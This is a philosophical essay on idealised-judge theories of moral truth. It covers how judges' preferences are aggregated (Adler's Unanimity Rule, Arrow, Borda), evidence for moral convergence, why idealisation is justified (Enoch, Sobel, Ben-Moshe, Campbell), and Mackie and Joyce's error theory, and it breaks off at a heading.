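Other ways of combining rankings are unlikely to work better than majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining two or more people's preferences over three or more options can satisfy five conditions that all seem plausible.

Arrow required the final ranking to be complete, so that for any two options either one is better or they are equally good. Adler drops this requirement and allows some options to be incomparable. He then asks which methods satisfy the following conditions:

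1. If every judge prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. If every judge ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, then *x* is at least as good.
2. Every judge counts equally.
3. The comparison between *x* and *y* depends only on how the judges rank those two, not on what they think of other options.
4. The method works for every possible combination of consistent rankings.

Adler proves that if there are more than two options, only one method satisfies all four conditions. He calls it the Unanimity Rule:

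*x is morally at least as good as y if and only if every judge ranks x at least as high as y.*

Under this rule the three policies are incomparable, because for each pair, some judge prefers one and another judge prefers the other. Incomparable policies are not equally good. Suppose the happiness policy and the liberty policy were equally good, and the government added to the happiness policy a free concert that all the judges welcomed. The happiness policy would then be better than the liberty policy. But the alien might welcome the concert and still prefer the liberty policy, in which case the two would remain incomparable.

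Another option might be to torture a stranger to entertain the public. If all three judges rank it last, each policy is better than the torture, even though no policy is better than another. So the judges can settle some questions while disagreeing about others. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith held that there are no moral facts unless fully rational agents converge. Adler replies that nobody has given an independent reason to believe this, and that many people see widespread moral disagreement and still think some moral claims are true.

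The Unanimity Rule also changes how the community theorist should treat indifference. On the earlier formula, one alien judge who felt nothing about a stranger's pain could prevent torture from being wrong. On Adler's rule, sparing the stranger is better than torturing him if at least one judge prefers it and every other judge either prefers it or is indifferent. A judge who prefers the torture, or who regards the two options as incomparable, would still block that result.

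This depends on the second part of Adler's first condition, which he finds powerful but expects some readers to resist. They might think that if some judges prefer *x* and others are indifferent, the judges disagree and neither option is better. Adler notes that a weaker condition about indifference would allow other methods, including one on which *x* is better only if every judge prefers it. All of these methods still make two options incomparable whenever the judges' preferences conflict.

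His last condition is demanding because the method must handle even rankings that perhaps no ideal judge would have. Adler gives the example of three options that differ only in whether nobody, ten babies or 100,000 babies are tortured. It is hard to believe that an ideal judge would prefer the last. If the judges' possible rankings are limited in certain ways, majority voting never produces a cycle. For example, every judge might have a favourite tax rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. With an odd number of judges, majority voting would then produce a consistent ranking.

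So a theorist might use majority voting for taxes and the Unanimity Rule for other matters. Adler objects that if moral facts come from the judges' preferences alone, the same pattern of preferences should have the same result whether the options are taxes or hospitals. He also thinks some choices leave every ranking open, such as a choice among physical injury, a serious loss of liberty and pain. If enough choices are like this, the Unanimity Rule has to apply to all choices among three or more options.

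A theorist can avoid that conclusion by giving up the third condition. Under the Borda rule, each judge gives two points to the best of three options, one to the next and none to the worst. In the policy example, each policy receives three points, so they are equally good and the circle disappears. But suppose three of five judges rank happiness first, liberty second and health last, while the other two rank liberty first, health second and happiness last. Liberty wins by seven points to six. If the government drops the health policy, happiness beats liberty by three votes to two.

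Adler thinks it would be odd if the comparison between happiness and liberty depended on whether the government was also considering a health policy. But he concedes that the Unanimity Rule may leave too many options incomparable, and that a theorist who finds this intolerable might reasonably give up the third condition.

We could also count how strongly each judge prefers an option. Adler doubts that moral preferences have strengths of this kind, because we don't say that saving a forest would give one person more "moral satisfaction" than another. He also claims that we think of options only as better or worse, without degrees of moral goodness. That seems doubtful, since people often say that murder is much worse than theft. It would still be hard to find a scale for comparing a human's disapproval with an alien's.

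Adler assumes a finite number of judges who actually exist. The community theorist can't share this assumption, because her judges are hypothetical. There is no number of possible human judges or possible alien judges, so "most of the judges" has no clear meaning for her community. The Unanimity Rule requires no counting, but it becomes far more demanding when the judges are hypothetical, because a single possible member who preferred the torture would make the two options incomparable.

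### Four responses to divergence

Suppose Ines says it was right for the doctor to hide the diagnosis, Karl says it was wrong, and fully idealised judges would be divided. A theorist can insist on unanimity, count the judges, say that there is no definite answer, or relativise the theory. These responses differ in what they imply about Ines and Karl.

| Response | Ines, who says "right" | Karl, who says "wrong" |
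|---|---|---|
| Truth only where all the judges agree | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Majority or another method of counting | Correct if the count favours approval | Correct if the count favours disapproval |
| Indeterminacy | Neither correct nor mistaken | Neither correct nor mistaken |
| Relativisation | Correct if her own judges approve | Correct if his own judges disapprove |

Requiring the judges to be unanimous keeps the theory non-relativist and follows directly from Firth's formula. It also implies that when the judges disagree, both sides of a serious argument are mistaken, which is surprising, though most people can accept it occasionally. A more serious problem is that if even one judge approved of slavery after full reflection, slavery wouldn't be wrong.

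Counting the judges' votes avoids this veto, but it requires a finite group and a way to deal with voting cycles. If each individual had one vote, a populous species could also determine what is wrong for every other species.

Indeterminacy is more useful for borderline cases of who counts as a judge. It may be unclear how much concern for complaints makes a being a judge, just as it is unclear how few hairs make a man bald. If all the judges would disapprove of an act wherever one draws the line, the act is definitely wrong. If whether they all disapprove depends on where one draws the line, there may be no definite answer. But when it is clear who the judges are and they clearly disagree, it is definitely false that they all approve and definitely false that they all disapprove, which brings the theorist back to the question of unanimity.

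Relativising moral truth allows both Ines and Karl to be correct. Adler suggests that a relativist might count a group as a standard of moral truth only if its idealised members would agree, which guarantees an answer within each group. But each group, like Lewis's "we", may shrink to a single person.

Brandt tried to postpone the choice. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that "morally wrong" should mean prohibited by any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for the agent's society. If they would not all support the same code, he thought it might be better to define the word by the code that I, or you, would support if fully rational. On this proposal, nobody can tell whether Ines and Karl contradict each other without first knowing whether fully rational people would agree.

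The community theorist has the most reason to require unanimity, because she wants a fixed standard and can't count her judges. She then has to hope that the judges would agree about a lot.

### Agreement about cooperation

Admitting only human judges would make agreement more likely. Adler mentions that a non-relativist could do this and then try to show that idealised human beings would converge because of their shared genetic makeup. Studies of existing societies can show how much people already agree, but not what idealised people would think.

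In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven behaviours: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. The researchers used a database of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, which were chosen to be fairly independent of one another. They searched more than 600,000 words about ethics in these reports and recorded whether people treated each behaviour as good or bad.

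They found 962 moral evaluations of the seven behaviours in the reports, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by adding 196. Reading it all would have taken too long, so they made a dictionary of words associated with each value and had a computer count them. They checked the computer's results against the earlier hand coding. They again found most of the values in most of the societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living. Word counts show that a topic comes up, but they are weaker evidence of what people think about it.

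The first result is a problem for anyone who believes that human moralities have nothing in common, but it helps less with the questions that divide judges. The three judges in the voting example all valued happiness, liberty and health, but disagreed about how to rank them. Two societies can likewise admire loyalty both to relatives and to the group, yet disagree about whether a woman should report her brother for theft. The dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) criticises C. D. Meyers's attempt to explain away moral disagreements by arguing that the two sides share their values.

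None of the seven behaviours protects strangers, either. The members of a society could help their families, return favours, honour the brave, obey their chiefs and respect property, and still torture prisoners for amusement. Slave societies have had most of these values. The studies therefore provide very little evidence of agreement about torture for amusement, the act that the community theorist most wants to condemn.

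### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser (2017) explain why agreement about cooperation might be more than a shared habit. They argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and about the conditions and practices that support or undermine it. Our ancestors depended on each other for food, defence and childcare. People who understood what kept cooperation going could choose better partners and avoid damaging quarrels, so true moral beliefs helped them succeed.

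If Sterelny and Fraser are right, informed judges would tend to agree because they would be learning about the same thing. Their agreement would not be what makes cooperative practices good, so the explanation is closer to Socrates' side of the Euthyphro question than to Firth's. But a community theorist can still use the evolutionary story as a reason to expect creatures with similar problems to respond similarly.

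Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, because tracking the truth about cooperation is just part of what shaped moral thinking. It is hard to say which parts of moral thinking would survive idealisation. They also have to specify whose cooperation matters. A caste system can support stable cooperation for centuries, and so can an alliance between two tribes against a third. Informed judges might agree about what sustains these arrangements but disagree about whether they are good.

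### Does the spread of liberal values help?

History may also provide evidence of agreement about strangers. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery, judicial torture and the subjection of women. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that the best explanation for this movement towards liberal values is that people have gradually discovered moral truths. In *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence*, Jeroen Hopster (2020) replies that we can explain it better without such truths. On his account, societies have become more alike in their economies and technology, people have learned from history, and larger, more connected societies need norms that let strangers cooperate.

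There is a good case that the trend supports neither side. Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. A realist expects people to converge if they are good at discovering moral truths, and an anti-realist expects them to converge if they live under similar pressures and learn from one another. Each can also explain a lack of convergence, the realist by prejudice and the anti-realist by different circumstances. Without independent reason to think that people are good at discovering moral truths, we can't tell from the trend which explanation is correct.

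The community theorist can use the trend without taking a side on realism, but she needs to know what caused it. If people gave up slavery because they learned what it was like for slaves and listened to their complaints, the change resembles idealisation, and more idealisation might move others in the same direction. If liberal values spread because liberal countries were rich and had powerful armies, the trend provides little evidence about informed reflection. Both causes probably played a part. A few centuries is also a short time, and the trend has reversed in some places.

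### Evidence from one species

The 256 societies are a large sample for a theory about human judges, but closer to a sample of one for a theory about all informed, socially sophisticated beings. Their members all share human brains, long childhoods and a common ancestry, so studying more societies would tell us little about whether other kinds of beings would make the same moral judgements.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought that such creatures would still have some feeling of right and wrong, or a conscience. Such a species would have many of the dispositions in the membership rule, but it might disagree with every human society about killing one's brother.

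Any creatures that gain by working together risk having others take the benefits without contributing, so aliens might well value returning favours and resent cheats too. This argument depends on the problem the creatures face rather than on their biology, so it gives the theorist better grounds for optimism than the anthropological studies do. But it applies only to individuals who can help or harm each other, so it does not predict how aliens would treat a stranger who can do neither. The theorist could require every judge to care about such strangers, but then the judges would agree on this only because she had defined them that way.

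People also argue online about the "convergent morality thesis", the idea that sufficiently intelligent and reflective minds would arrive at much the same morality. Sceptics say that we share intuitions such as a preference for happiness over misery because we share a human nature, and that beings with very different values would find those intuitions as arbitrary as we would find theirs. Their opponents reply that when we ask which moral standard is really warranted, we are not just asking what our own standard implies. Even if that is correct, it shows only that there may be something for different minds to agree about, and gives no evidence that they would agree.

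Wei Dai's post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes several possibilities that the word "convergence" can cover. In one, most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences because there are facts about what one should want and successful civilisations tend to discover them. In another, most intelligent beings can discover what everyone should value and are partly moved by it, but other parts of their minds often control what they do. The community theorist could accept the second possibility, since she needs the judges to approve of the same things but doesn't need them to behave well. But both possibilities allow exceptions, and on her formula even a rare exception matters if it meets the membership rule.

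## Why idealise, and why choose these judges?

The community theorist could get more agreement among her judges by requiring more knowledge, impartiality or concern for others, until nobody who approved of torture was left. But she needs a reason for each requirement, and "it gives the right answers" is a poor one, because the judges' responses are supposed to determine which answers are right.

An ideal-observer theorist can't drop the demands on the ideal judge either. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues that if an act is wrong for you whenever you happen to disapprove of it, you are already as good a judge as you could ever be, so moral progress is impossible and reflection is a waste of time. A theory that allows people to be mistaken has to count some responses as better than others.

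### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch argues that response-dependence theorists have no good reason to prefer idealised responses to actual ones. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the time did depend on your watch, so that whatever it showed was correct, you would have no reason to worry about the battery.

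A robust realist can explain why the idealised judge should be calm and informed. Such a judge is more likely to notice what is right, just as a well-kept watch is more likely to show the correct time. An ideal-observer theorist can't use this explanation, because she thinks the judge's approval is what makes an act right.

Enoch suspects that these theorists start with people's actual responses, find that those give absurd results, and then idealise to avoid them. He calls this ad hoc. Even if the idealised theory gave the right verdict in every case, he would want some further reason to believe it, since a clever theorist could construct many theories with the same verdicts.

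David Lewis found a further reason in the way we already justify claims about value. If we aren't sure whether something is worth having, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more afterwards. If a man recommends lifelong solitude and turns out to have no idea what it involves, we stop treating him as a good judge of it. Similarly, people settle arguments about a shirt's colour by carrying it to a window, so a philosopher who thinks colour consists in how things look has a reason to choose daylight as the standard.

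Enoch accepts that we treat value this way, but he thinks we do so because we assume there is an independent fact to discover. If he is right, our practice fits the realist's explanation of idealisation better than Lewis's, even if the assumption is false.

Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute a theorist who says our ordinary idea of value is confused and offers a replacement. The replacement would keep the habit of imagining things fully but drop the belief in independent facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in this revisionary spirit. Enoch's objection is therefore most damaging to someone like Firth, who claimed to describe what moral words already mean.

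### Sobel's ice-cream test

Sobel also thinks Enoch missed the best reason for idealising, which is that people sometimes want a false picture of a thing rather than the thing itself. He argues that this matters for theories of well-being on which a thing is good for someone because she wants it. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are badly suited. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is very different from the one she would get. Sobel therefore gives the idealised person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option.

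He compares this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester makes sure that she is equally hungry for each flavour, has her clean her palate between tastings and varies the order. The tester does not need to know her favourite in advance, and the test can even be double-blind. There is an independent fact about what each flavour tastes like to her, but her liking still decides which one is her favourite.

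This answers the example of the watch well, because it gives the theorist an independent fact for the idealised judge to track without making it a fact about value. Sobel adds that nobody would choose full information to rig a theory, because it is so hard to work out what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch also claimed that actual desires are the natural starting point, because these theorists want to connect a person's good with the person she really is. Railton, for example, thought that nothing could be good for someone if it left her completely alienated. Sobel replies that we don't usually feel alienated from the desires we would have if we knew more. A visitor who asks local people where to eat would be very odd if she ignored their advice because she didn't yet want what they recommended.

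Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again asking why theorists who build normative facts out of our responses privilege some of those responses over others. One could press this point against Sobel by granting that an informed desire fits its object better, then asking why fit should give a desire authority if value comes from desire alone. Sobel's position seems stronger, because a theory on which getting what you want is good for you needs a test for when you really want something, and having an accurate view of it is a reasonable test.

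But his argument justifies only one of the conditions that an ideal-observer theory needs. The councillor who owns land next to the proposed hospital could foresee the tenants' distress perfectly and still prefer her profit, so the argument gives no reason to require impartiality. It also doesn't identify the judge. The obvious judge of a person's well-being is that person, but a moral question affects many people and has no obvious judge.

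### The wish to deserve praise

Ben-Moshe defends a wider set of conditions by describing how people come to want them. He imagines a mother who praises her son for a drawing that his brother made. The boy may be pleased at first, but the praise soon stops satisfying him because she is mistaken about who drew it. Later he may also discount her opinion of his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for someone with no stake in the matter. People who want to deserve praise therefore come on their own to demand information and disinterestedness in a judge, and Smith's impartial spectator has more of both than any actual bystander.

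This answers the charge that philosophers add the conditions only to get the verdicts they want. Ben-Moshe needs another step to show that the spectator's approval makes acts right. He argues that since our approval constitutes our first assessment of an act, approval under better conditions constitutes the truth about it. That doesn't follow, because our first assessment of a tree's distance may consist in how far away it looks, and we can correct it by looking again in better light, but the distance itself doesn't consist in how the tree looks. Ben-Moshe says he isn't trying to refute realists. He is writing for people who already doubt that there are independent moral facts, and they may find this step easier to accept.

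Impartiality sounds like a moral requirement, so including it as a condition raises a separate worry about circularity. Ben-Moshe admits he relies on our already associating morality with impartiality, but he tries to assume as little as possible. Even a slaveholder expects a judge to be impartial between two slaveholders. The theory starts from this narrow impartiality and leaves open how far it extends, and information and sympathy then widen it.

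His example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton replied to people who said that African women lacked the finer feelings of Europeans. He had lived among Africans for a long time and had often slept alone in their towns, in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door. No sensible man would have tried that in London. People had also assured him that African parents commonly sold their children, but he wrote that he had never heard of a single case.

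If people exclude others because of false beliefs like these, better information can correct those beliefs without any moral assumption. This may be slow and need help. Ben-Moshe allows that Newton's religious conversion, which came forty years before the essay, partly explains why he changed his mind. Many other captains had the same chances to learn and kept trading.

Some exclusions don't depend on false beliefs. The members of the slaveholding species, which ignores complaints from those of low rank, might know exactly how it feels to be worked to death and still be scrupulously fair to one another. A referee can be impartial between two teams without considering the interests of the people selling drinks outside. To show that the slaveholders are biased, rather than impartial within a smaller group, the theorist has to make the moral assumption that the interests of low-ranking members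 should count.

### Building benevolence into the judge

Information and consistency are the easiest traits to justify, but they don't produce anything we would recognise as morality, since the planner and the coherent Caligula could both have them. Adding impartiality isn't enough, because a judge who was equally indifferent to everyone, or who wished everyone equal harm, would still be impartial. If the theorist instead makes the judge good or fair, she gets recognisable morality, but she is then using moral words to explain moral words.

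Ben-Moshe looks for a position in between. His spectator has knowledge, impartiality and sympathy, but he doesn't add benevolence. He hopes sympathy will make that unnecessary, because Smith observed that we enjoy sharing other people's feelings and are hurt when we can't. This may rule out a cruel spectator, but whether it rules out one who shares an onlooker's enjoyment of torture as readily as the victim's agony is less clear, unless the agony is so much greater that it outweighs the enjoyment.

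Campbell builds benevolence in from the start. His theory comes to this:

*x has moral value if and only if, and because, an observer who is informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal would respond to it in a suitable way.*

An informed observer knows all the relevant facts. A minimal observer has the simplest psychology compatible with its other traits, so it has no sense of honour or national loyalty unless benevolence somehow requires them. Campbell counts any response as suitable except belief and other attitudes whose only standard of correctness is truth. A benevolent observer has an impartial "final care" for the welfare of conscious creatures, meaning that it cares about their welfare for its own sake.

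Benevolence in this sense is a purely psychological trait, so the definition contains no moral words. "Welfare" is harder to classify, because what is good for someone is a question about value, though not a moral one. If Campbell explained welfare in terms of what a creature would want with full information, he would need Sobel's answer to Enoch for that part of the theory.

But the choice of benevolence may still depend on a moral judgement, as the choice of compassion would have for Firth. Suppose we replace Campbell's observer with a malevolent twin that impartially wants conscious creatures to suffer, and wants this for its own sake. The twin can be just as rational and well informed, and its psychology is just as simple. Campbell wants a theory that fits with naturalism, roughly the view that the world contains only what the sciences could in principle study, but the twin fits with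 naturalism too. So none of these considerations explains why we should consult the benevolent observer rather than the twin.

Campbell's method offers a reply, because he asks which concept of moral value we would do best to adopt. As he describes it, the purpose of a concept of *moral* value involves concern for the lives of friends and distant strangers, and a concept that made suffering valuable would not serve that purpose. It would be like defining "healthy" so that it applied to people with fevers. On this reply, benevolence belongs in the definition because of what the concept is for, and the theorist need not pretend to have derived it from neutral premises. Enoch's concession also protects Campbell, because Campbell's proposal is openly revisionary.

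The drawback is that the theory can't independently support valuing welfare. If someone asks why suffering matters morally, Campbell can answer that a benevolent observer would care about it, but he built that concern into his definition of the observer. The theory still has surprising consequences for people who accept this starting point. Campbell concludes that welfare is the only thing with essential moral value. He also accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. And he would replace talk of duty and wrongness with comparisons of better and worse. Many people who think of themselves as benevolent reject all three claims, so the definition doesn't just repeat what they already believed. But it favours utilitarians over people who value fairness or loyalty for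 their own sake.

The community theorist requires less of her judges than Campbell does. They must give some weight to one another's complaints, but they can also care about fairness, promises or liberty. This leaves more for them to discover by reflecting together, but she can be less sure that they will condemn what she expects them to. If the slaveholding species only just qualified as judges, for example, it might not condemn slavery. Any theorist who gives the judges some concern for others faces this tradeoff, because the more concern she includes, the more confident she can be of their verdicts, but the less their agreement explains those verdicts.

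### Could anyone know enough?

Sobel says that his case for idealising weakens to the extent that the idealised person can't have a perfect forecast. He had argued in 1994 that nobody could have one, and David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb criticised theories of well-being on the same ground in separate articles. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would need to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like. But after many kisses, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. Nobody can clear away the experience of one life before sampling the next, the way an ice-cream tester can clean the palate between flavours.

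If she forgot each kiss before the next, she would experience every one as her first, but she couldn't compare them, because that requires remembering them together. Someone who remembers a hundred first kisses may find them all slightly comic, though none of them was comic at the time. Other experiences exclude each other more sharply. She has to believe in God to know from the inside what a nun's faith is like, and she has to lack that belief to know what it is like to be a contented atheist.

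The order in which she learns things may matter too. If she would prefer whichever life she learned about last, the convent or the secular one, there may be no single answer to what she would want when fully informed. *On the limits of idealized values*, whose author had tended to favour theories of this kind, lists indeterminacy and circularity among their main problems.

A moral judge has an even harder task than a person comparing her own possible lives. To judge the hospital plan, Firth's observer has to imagine vividly, and all at once, the loss of hundreds of homes and the treatment of thousands of patients. Railton's judge has to imagine being in each position and decide in which one getting one's way would matter more. Both theories require one mind to hold all these experiences together, which may be impossible.

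The community of judges can divide the work of learning what different lives are like, so nobody has to live every life. A member who has lost a home and one who nearly died for lack of a hospital can tell each other about it. But someone still has to compare the two experiences, and a description is usually less vivid than the experience, so each may underestimate what the other went through. The comparison is harder with the alien, because it may have senses and emotions that correspond to nothing in human life.

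The theorist can respond by requiring less knowledge of the judge. Ben-Moshe lets the amount of knowledge a judge needs depend on the case, and Sobel notes that Lewis required accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every fact. The theorist could say that a judge knows enough when nothing further she could learn would change her response, a condition she can meet without learning everything. In the case of torture for amusement, the victim's agony is so much greater than the onlooker's entertainment that a rough understanding of both should be enough for most social beings. The hospital plan is a much closer case. There might always be another detail about the tenants or the patients that would change the judge's response, and if the order in which she learns the details matters, there may be no stable response to the plan.

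So the objection shows that idealised judges' verdicts would be least reliable in close cases, where people most want help, but not that the judges would have no verdicts.

### Why these judges?

Even perfect knowledge would not settle whose responses the theorist should consult. She can choose from several groups, each with an advantage the others lack.

| Judges | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
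| All rational agents | The theorist doesn't exclude anyone who can reason | One coherent Caligula can prevent torture from being wrong |
| All sentient beings | Everyone who can suffer has a say | A mouse can't assess a policy, and an informed tiger might not care about anyone else's pain |
| All human beings | We have good evidence about their responses | An alien with the same concerns as ours has no say |
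| Informed social beings | The alien can judge and the planner can't | The theorist has to explain why caring about a shared life qualifies someone to judge |

The community can protect mice without making them judges. This weakens the case for admitting every sentient being as a judge, which often rests on the thought that whoever can be hurt should count. Idealising a mouse until it could assess a policy would also leave little of the original mouse.

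Choosing social beings because they give better verdicts would repeat the mistake Enoch describes. The theorist needs a reason that doesn't depend on their verdicts. We can test any reason she gives by asking whether a rival group could use it to define its own "good". For example, a group of planners might use "good" for whatever informed planners would approve of, and the slaveholding species might use it for whatever its high-ranking members would approve of.

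### What morality is for

The theorist might appeal to the function of morality. Wong thinks that moralities exist partly to regulate conflict, and Sterelny and Fraser think that moral facts are facts about cooperation. If morality regulates life among beings who depend on one another, it seems natural to consult those beings. Moral standards also work largely through approval, guilt and resentment, so a being that feels none of these can't take part in morality in the usual way.

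This principled reason explains why a judge's concern for a shared life matters and its species doesn't. But the purpose of a practice doesn't generally make the participants its judges. Traffic rules exist to regulate drivers, yet an engineer who has never driven may know better than any driver which rules prevent crashes. The planner might likewise predict very well which moral code would hold a society together. To prefer the participants' responses to the planner's prediction, the theorist has to add that a code should be acceptable to the people who live under it. Many of us believe this, but it is close to a moral principle itself.

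The slaveholding species could justify its own "good" in the same way, since its code regulates its social life, perhaps very efficiently. The planners have a weaker case because they have no social life to regulate, although a group that had signed a treaty could say that its "good" keeps the peace. An appeal to function therefore excludes the solitary planner but not several other rivals.

### What social life teaches

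Another possibility is that social beings make better judges because they know things that others don't. Someone who has never depended on anybody may not understand what it is like to be humiliated or betrayed. If so, Sobel's argument for information would also support the membership rule, since judges need an accurate picture of what they are judging and only social beings could have it.

Of the three answers, this one relies least on moral assumptions and would be the hardest for rivals to copy. How humiliation feels to its victim doesn't depend on who is asking. The planners can define their own "good", but they can't claim that their judges understand humiliation better than ours do.

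This argument supports requiring judges to have experience, but not requiring them to care about others. Knave understands betrayal well because he practises it. If the planner could find out what humiliation feels like, perhaps by temporarily altering itself, it would also qualify as a judge, and could then go back to counting sand with its aims unchanged. Social experience is also only one kind of experience. Octopuses live mostly alone, so a judge who wants to know what captivity is like for an octopus might learn more from another solitary creature than from a sociable one. The argument leads towards a judge who has had every kind of experience, and the example of first kisses suggests that no such judge is possible.

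It also takes for granted which knowledge is relevant. Planners who want to know what is good in their sense need to know a great deal about sand but nothing about humiliation. The theorist will say that morality concerns how beings treat one another. That is surely right, but it is a claim about the subject of morality, so she has to rely on the argument from function again.

### Choosing a useful concept

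Finally, the theorist can say that she stipulates the membership rule. People with different aims and from different societies want to be able to complain about one another's conduct and to appeal to something beyond their own preferences. A concept that refers to the responses of informed, social beings lets them do both. She recommends the concept for this purpose, as Campbell recommends his, and doesn't claim to have discovered it in the meaning of the word or the nature of reason.

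"Edible" is a comparable word. It ordinarily means roughly "safe for human beings to eat". If cows could speak, they might use a similar word for what cows can safely eat, and grass would be edible in their sense but not in ours. Neither we nor the cows would be mistaken. But whether a mushroom is edible in our sense doesn't depend on who is speaking, and a cow that used our word to call it edible could be wrong. In the same way, torture can be wrong by the community's standard whoever is speaking, even if other beings have other standards.

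This answer is principled in a limited way. A stipulation can't be false, but we can argue about how well it suits its purpose. A concept that referred only to the citizens of one city would be no use for settling a complaint from outside it. If the concept referred to all rational agents, we could hardly ever use it to condemn anything, unless Kantians are right about reason.

It also concedes the most to rivals. The planners can recommend their own concept for their own purpose, and so can the slaveholders. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, discusses an argument of this kind from Street. She points out that other communities' evaluative words could have referred to different properties, and denies that anything outside everyone's evaluative attitudes could make one community's sense of "good" better than another's. The theorist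 could appeal to the naturalness of her grouping against an eccentric rival, but not to show that she chose the right group. "Informed social beings" is a more natural category than "informed social beings born on a Thursday", but "rational agents" and "sentient beings" are at least as natural. A stipulation also cannot give a word what many realists hope for, which Gibbard, quoted in the same paper, describes as a property that somehow includes "conclusive to-be-doneness".

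She would have trouble getting the judges themselves to confirm the choice. Sayre-McCord considered a test like this for Smith's theory, and Ben-Moshe explains why it is hard to run. If we ask the impartial spectator whether we should rely on him, he will say yes, because he has only his own standard to judge by. If we ask a different spectator, we have to explain why that one isn't the standard of morality. The community faces the same dilemma. Informed social beings would probably approve of our consulting them, just as planners would approve of our consulting planners.

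Ben-Moshe's solution is a different test, in which actual people ask whether they can recognise the best version of their own ethical selves in the idealised judge. He thinks most people could do this with Smith's spectator, who is human and only modestly idealised, but not with Firth's observer, who is too remote. He defends this test by arguing that a higher standard would either be unintelligible or mean nothing to us.

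Whether we recognise ourselves in the judges is a sensible test for human beings choosing a standard to live by, and it gives them a reason to prefer the community to an omniscient stranger. But it favours judges who resemble the people applying it. The slaveholders would recognise themselves in a wiser slaveholder, and the planner would recognise itself in a planner that counted faster. The alien might recognise itself in the community as easily as we do, or it might think poorly of what we contributed.

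## What each view can say to a rational being that does not care

A person who recognises herself in the idealised judges already has some motive to heed them, but a planner that wants only to count sand has none. If an onlooker promises to help with the counting in return for the entertainment of seeing a stranger tortured, the planner can torture the stranger even though it knows the judges would disapprove.

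The claim that the torture is wrong therefore doesn't motivate the planner. Philosophers can still disagree about whether the claim is true and whether the planner has a reason to stop.

### Five answers

The table compares what five views imply. The planner has the non-moral facts right, so "mistake" means a fault in its reasoning or in its grasp of morality. A cell begins with "Disputed" where people who hold the same broad view disagree.

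| View | Is the torture wrong? | Does the planner have a reason to stop? | Is it making a mistake? | What the view pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Disputed: a human with the right sentiments can truly say so on Prinz's account, but Harman finds it odd to call it wrong *of the planner* | No | No | Someone with different sentiments or agreements may truly deny that it is wrong |
| Fixed human standard | Yes, if human beings as they actually are would disapprove | Disputed: no if reasons depend on aims, but Dogramaci can say yes | Disputed: McDowell can say that it misses what torture merits | An alien with the same concerns as ours has no say |
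| Idealised community | Yes, if all the judges would disapprove | No, if reasons depend on aims | No | The planner can know that it acts wrongly and have no reason to care |
| Agreement of all rational agents | Yes, if they would all agree | Yes | Disputed: Korsgaard finds a contradiction, while Smith in 1994 found a failure to want what it would want if fully rational | One coherent Caligula would refute it |
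| Robust realism | Yes | Disputed: Parfit would say yes, but a realist can hold that some wrong acts give the agent no reason to stop | Disputed: yes if it is ignoring a reason it has | It is hard to explain how evolved minds could match facts that are independent of all responses |

Defenders of almost every view in the table can call the torture wrong. Only the view that all rational agents would agree implies that the planner could discover its mistake just by thinking harder, and nobody has yet shown that it could. The community theorist has to accept that the planner may have no reason to stop, and some philosophers think that if it has none, the torture isn't wrong.

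### Mackie and Joyce on authority

Mackie thought that moral claims presuppose an authority that nothing has. Richard Joyce developed the argument in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Moral claims presuppose demands that bind people whatever they want and whatever code they accept.
2. There are no such demands.
3. Therefore, no act is morally right or wrong.

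This conclusion is called moral error theory. In *Error theory*, Joyce compares it with atheism. An atheist thinks that "God loves you" is a genuine assertion but that nothing in the world makes it true. An error theorist thinks the same about "torture is wrong".

Mackie thought that whether an act meets a given moral standard is an objective matter, like whether a chess move breaks the rules. He could therefore agree that torture violates a human standard, or the standard of a community of informed, social judges. But he thought that people who call an act wrong also mean that the agent has a reason to avoid it, whatever she wants.

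If he was right, the mere possibility of one rational being like the planner, with no reason to be moral, would show that morality lacks the authority it claims. It would follow that torture isn't wrong even when human beings do it. The community theorist could keep her standard, but she would have to call it a replacement for morality.

Joyce supports his first premise by pointing out that we condemn people without asking what they want. If we learn that a murderer did not care about morality, we still judge that he acted wrongly. We also blame him, and Joyce thinks blaming someone implies that he ignored reasons that applied to him.

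### Finlay's reply

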